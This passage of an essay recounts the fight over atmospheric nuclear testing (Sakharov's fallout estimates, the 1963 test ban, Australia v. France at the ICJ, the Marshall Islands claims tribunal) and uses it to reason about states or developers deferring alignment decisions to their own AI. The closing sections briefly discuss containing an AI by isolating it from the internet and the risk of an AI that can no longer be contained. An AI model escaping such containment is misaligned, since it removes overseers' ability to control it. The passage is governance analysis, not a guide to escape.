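| Other radioactive fallout | Strontium and caesium add half as much again | about 10,000 cases |

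In 1958, Andrei Sakharov estimated that nuclear tests had totaled 50 megatons and that their fallout would harm or kill 500,000 people. He thought this was conservative and that the true number might already be a million.

Sakharov's calculation assumes that harm is proportional to dose, even at very small doses, so a tiny risk to each person adds up to many victims among billions of people. If radiation is harmless below some dose, most of the people he counted as victims would be unharmed. Edward Teller, the leading American advocate of the hydrogen bomb, played down the danger from fallout and promised "clean" bombs that would produce very little of it. Sakharov replied that even these bombs would release neutrons, which would produce carbon-14.

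Sakharov's estimate has held up fairly well. Von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, checked it against later figures from the UN and the US National Academies. Atmospheric tests had a total yield of 440 megatons by 1980, and scaling up Sakharov's figure for carbon-14 gives about 3 million victims. The modern figures are a total radiation dose of 26 million person-sieverts and a risk of 0.05 to 0.2 cancers per sievert, which together give 1.3 to 5.2 million cancers. Sakharov overestimated the future population but underestimated the cancer risk, and the two errors roughly cancelled. The modern estimate also assumes that harm is proportional to dose, and it leaves out the ordinary carbon from fossil fuels, which dilutes the carbon-14 and reduces the harm.

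The risk to any one person is very small. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives 70 years, and the dose is spread over about 8,000 years, more than a trillion people would share it. Each would have between 1 and 5 chances in a million of a serious illness. A deferral with a 1% chance of killing everyone would be thousands of times more dangerous to each person than the carbon-14 from all atmospheric tests.

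Sakharov nevertheless thought the tests were a crime. His opponents compared them with cars, which also kill people in the course of progress. He answered that cars raise living standards and cause accidents only when somebody is careless, and that the careless driver is legally responsible. Every nuclear test causes harm, some of it to neutral countries and future generations who can't defend themselves. He added that "the crime cannot be punished", because nobody can prove that radiation from a test caused any particular death. Von Hippel agrees that the extra illnesses will never show up in health statistics, because cancer is so common for other reasons.

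### How atmospheric testing ended

Protest against the tests was widespread by the late 1950s. In Japan, more than 30 million people signed petitions against hydrogen bombs within about 18 months of Castle Bravo. About 11,000 scientists signed an appeal organised by the American chemist Linus Pauling, who estimated that carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with serious defects. *Linear vs Threshold* describes a sailing boat that entered Marshall Islands waters to protest against the American tests, and treats the voyage as a sign of worldwide concern.

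Measurements made the danger harder to dismiss. Fallout contained strontium-90, which collects in bones and teeth, and researchers in St. Louis found it in children's baby teeth. Von Hippel explains that explosion products like strontium-90 got more attention than carbon-14 because they don't occur in nature, so any trace of them must have come from a bomb. Parents could see that fallout had reached children without relying on a government's assurances or understanding a calculation about people living thousands of years later.

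None of this stopped the testing quickly. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain paused in 1959 and 1960, but in 1961 and 1962 the Soviet Union and the United States set off 176 tests with a combined yield of 264 megatons, 60% of the total yield of all atmospheric tests. Sakharov tried to persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the largest tests weren't needed, but Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

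The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 then frightened both sides. They were already negotiating a ban on all tests but couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow each year. Instruments abroad could detect an explosion in the atmosphere but couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Sakharov urged his government to ban tests everywhere except underground, and this time it agreed. In August 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on those terms.

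Von Hippel credits both the missile crisis and the protests for the test ban treaty, and their effects are hard to separate. The protesters also had an advantage that foreign objectors often lack, because the fallout fell on the testers' own citizens, some of whom could vote. The treaty gave outsiders most of what they needed, while the superpowers gave up rather little, since they carried on testing underground and had already released 409 of the eventual 440 megatons from atmospheric tests. France and China didn't sign, and added the other 31 megatons before they stopped atmospheric testing in 1974 and 1980, respectively.

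### Australia and New Zealand against France

France tested its weapons at Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia about 6,000 kilometres east of Australia. By early 1973 it had refused to stop, and it wouldn't tell Australia when it planned to test or how large the explosions would be. On 9 May Australia and New Zealand each took France to the International Court of Justice. The International Court of Justice (1973), in *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)*, listed Australia's claims:

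- Australia and every other country had a right to be free from atmospheric nuclear tests.
- Fallout that landed on Australia without its consent violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation.
- France was infringing the freedom of the high seas by polluting them and interfering with ships and aircraft.

The second claim is the most relevant to deferral because, under it, the lack of consent is itself an injury, so Australia wouldn't have had to show that anyone had fallen ill.

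France replied in a diplomatic note that its tests broke no rule of international law unless somebody could show that they had done damage. Australia's own radiation advisers had concluded in every report from 1967 to 1972 that the French fallout was no danger to public health. France asked which rule set a legal limit on radioactive pollution, if Australia thought there was one. France refused to take part in the case, partly because it had excluded disputes about national defence when it accepted the court's jurisdiction.

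The court acted within about six weeks. It voted 8 to 6 to tell France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory while the case was pending, and it made a similar order for New Zealand. The evidence, which included UN reports, didn't rule out that Australia might one day prove irreparable damage, and the court considered that enough to act on without finding that the fallout was harmful. But the order protected only Australia's claim about its own territory. It didn't cover the high seas or the right that Australia said all countries shared.

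Louis Ignacio-Pinto, one of the dissenting judges, asked why Australia's sovereignty should prevail when France was also exercising sovereignty by testing on its own territory. Australia had earlier approved and taken part in British and American atmospheric tests, including British ones on Australian soil, according to Bishop's digest of the case. This made it harder for Australia to argue that every such test was unlawful, though it didn't give France permission to expose Australians to fallout.

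France continued testing, with one series in July and August 1973 and another from June to September 1974. Australia recorded more fallout and told the court that France had committed "a clear and deliberate breach" of the order. New Zealand sent a frigate with a cabinet minister on board towards the test site. Its prime minister also wrote to the heads of government of every UN member asking for support, according to a minister's answer in the UK Parliament's *French Nuclear Tests*.

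In 1974 French officials began to say that the tests that summer would be the last in the atmosphere, because France was ready to test underground. Australia's attorney-general objected that this fell far short of a commitment. In December the International Court of Justice (1974) disagreed. It held that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the declaration or gives anything in return. Public statements by the French president and his ministers met this standard. Australia had wanted the atmospheric tests to end, and France now had a legal duty not to hold any more, so the court found by 9 votes to 6 that the claim no longer had any object, which left it nothing to decide (*Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)*, 1974). New Zealand's case ended in the same way.

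The court therefore never ruled on whether atmospheric testing was lawful. It also didn't decide whether the fallout had harmed anyone, whether Australia could object without proving harm, or whether one country could sue over a danger to the whole world. It awarded no damages, because Australia hadn't asked for any, and France suffered no penalty for ignoring the 1973 order. Four of the six dissenting judges jointly objected that Australia had wanted a ruling on the law as well as an end to the tests. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case, but the court refused because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with tests in the atmosphere.

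Australia and New Zealand got the result they wanted, but only after France had completed the tests it had planned for 1973 and 1974. It isn't clear how much their lawsuits contributed, since France said its technology had advanced far enough to test underground. But the lawsuits did turn some loosely worded French statements into a legal obligation. Similarly, if a president announced that no developer in the country would defer to its AI before foreign experts had tested it, and clearly meant to be bound, other states could argue that the announcement was binding. A company's promise wouldn't count, because the rule applies only to states.

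### Awards without money in the Marshall Islands

The Marshallese eventually got a tribunal of their own through a 1986 agreement with the United States, as Briscoe (2025) describes in *Revisiting the Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal*. The agreement created the tribunal to decide claims for injury and property damage, with a fund of $150 million. In return, the agreement settled all claims from the tests. US courts then dismissed the islanders' lawsuits because the islanders could go to the tribunal instead. The fund's planners had expected its investments to earn 12.5% a year, but they earned less.

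The Nuclear Claims Tribunal awarded the people of Bikini $563,315,500, but they received about $2.3 million, or 0.4%. When RNZ published *Nuclear claims tribunal awards compensation to Marshalls atoll*, the tribunal had awarded more than $90 million for injuries and more than $1.2 billion for land on three atolls. These awards already came to more than eight times the original fund. In 2007 the tribunal awarded the people of Rongelap another $1 billion, and the fund was almost empty by the end of that decade.

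The 1986 agreement let the Marshall Islands ask the US Congress for more money if circumstances changed. The Marshall Islands did so in 2000, and Girona.cat's *The Nuclear Claims Tribunal* puts the request at $3 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2005) reported that the US administration had found no change of circumstances and therefore no legal basis for further payment. The disagreement was partly scientific, because the administration also disputed the islanders' estimates of how far the fallout had spread and how large the doses were. By its own count, the United States has paid the affected communities more than $600 million, including money for health care and resettlement. But the Marshallese politician Kedi told a US House committee that the tribunal's awards still hadn't been settled after a new agreement in January 2023.

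The tribunal was independent enough to award far more than the United States wanted to pay, but it had no way to collect the money. Governments had fixed the size of the fund before the tribunal assessed the damage. A fund for people put at risk when a state defers to its own AI on alignment would have the same weakness if that state could set its contribution in advance and treat the matter as closed. The fund would need an enforceable right to call for more money.

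### How far the comparison holds

A state that defers to its own AI on alignment would be in much the same position as the states that tested nuclear weapons. It would act in the name of security and judge for itself whether the risk was acceptable. It would probably keep much of the evidence secret, and most of the people it endangered would have no part in the decision. Castle Bravo shows how badly a forecast can fail under those conditions, even when experts make it in good faith. The French tests show that official reassurance can also be right, or at least that the other side's experts may agree with it.

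The comparison is weaker on measurement. Any country with the right instruments could detect fallout. This gave Australia its evidence, made the baby teeth alarming, allowed the superpowers to ban atmospheric tests without inspecting each other's territory, and let other states check whether France was keeping its promise. A deferral would give people abroad nothing to measure, so in this respect it is more like the underground tests that the 1963 treaty left out. Outsiders who wanted a similar treaty on deferral would need inspectors inside the companies, or some other way to verify what the AI was deciding.

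Outsiders would also find the French demand for proof of damage harder to answer, since they would be objecting before a deferral had harmed anyone. The 1973 interim order is their most helpful precedent here, because the court acted on the mere possibility of irreparable harm. But the order was temporary, and France ignored it.

Each test also did limited harm, although before the first one, Trinity in 1945, there was some fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. Governments could therefore learn from Castle Bravo and several hundred other explosions, and they could stop at any time. People abroad had decades to organise, and they needed that time, since the superpowers took nine years after Bravo to sign the treaty. Outsiders might not have that long when a developer or state defers to its own AI on alignment, so the case for hearing their objections beforehand is much stronger than it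 was for any single test.

Nuclear testing, however, gave most outsiders very little in return. Some allies may have felt safer under American protection, but a farmer in Fiji or a fisherman in Peru gained nothing obvious from a French bomb. Outsiders could therefore reasonably demand that atmospheric tests stop, whereas some might want a deferral to AI to go ahead if they were sure of sharing in the gains.

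The testing states could also easily satisfy most of the objections by moving their explosions underground, where they could keep developing their weapons. A developer can do something similar while it is still testing an AI, by isolating it from the internet. But full deferral means trusting an AI that the developer can no longer contain, so no similar measure is available.
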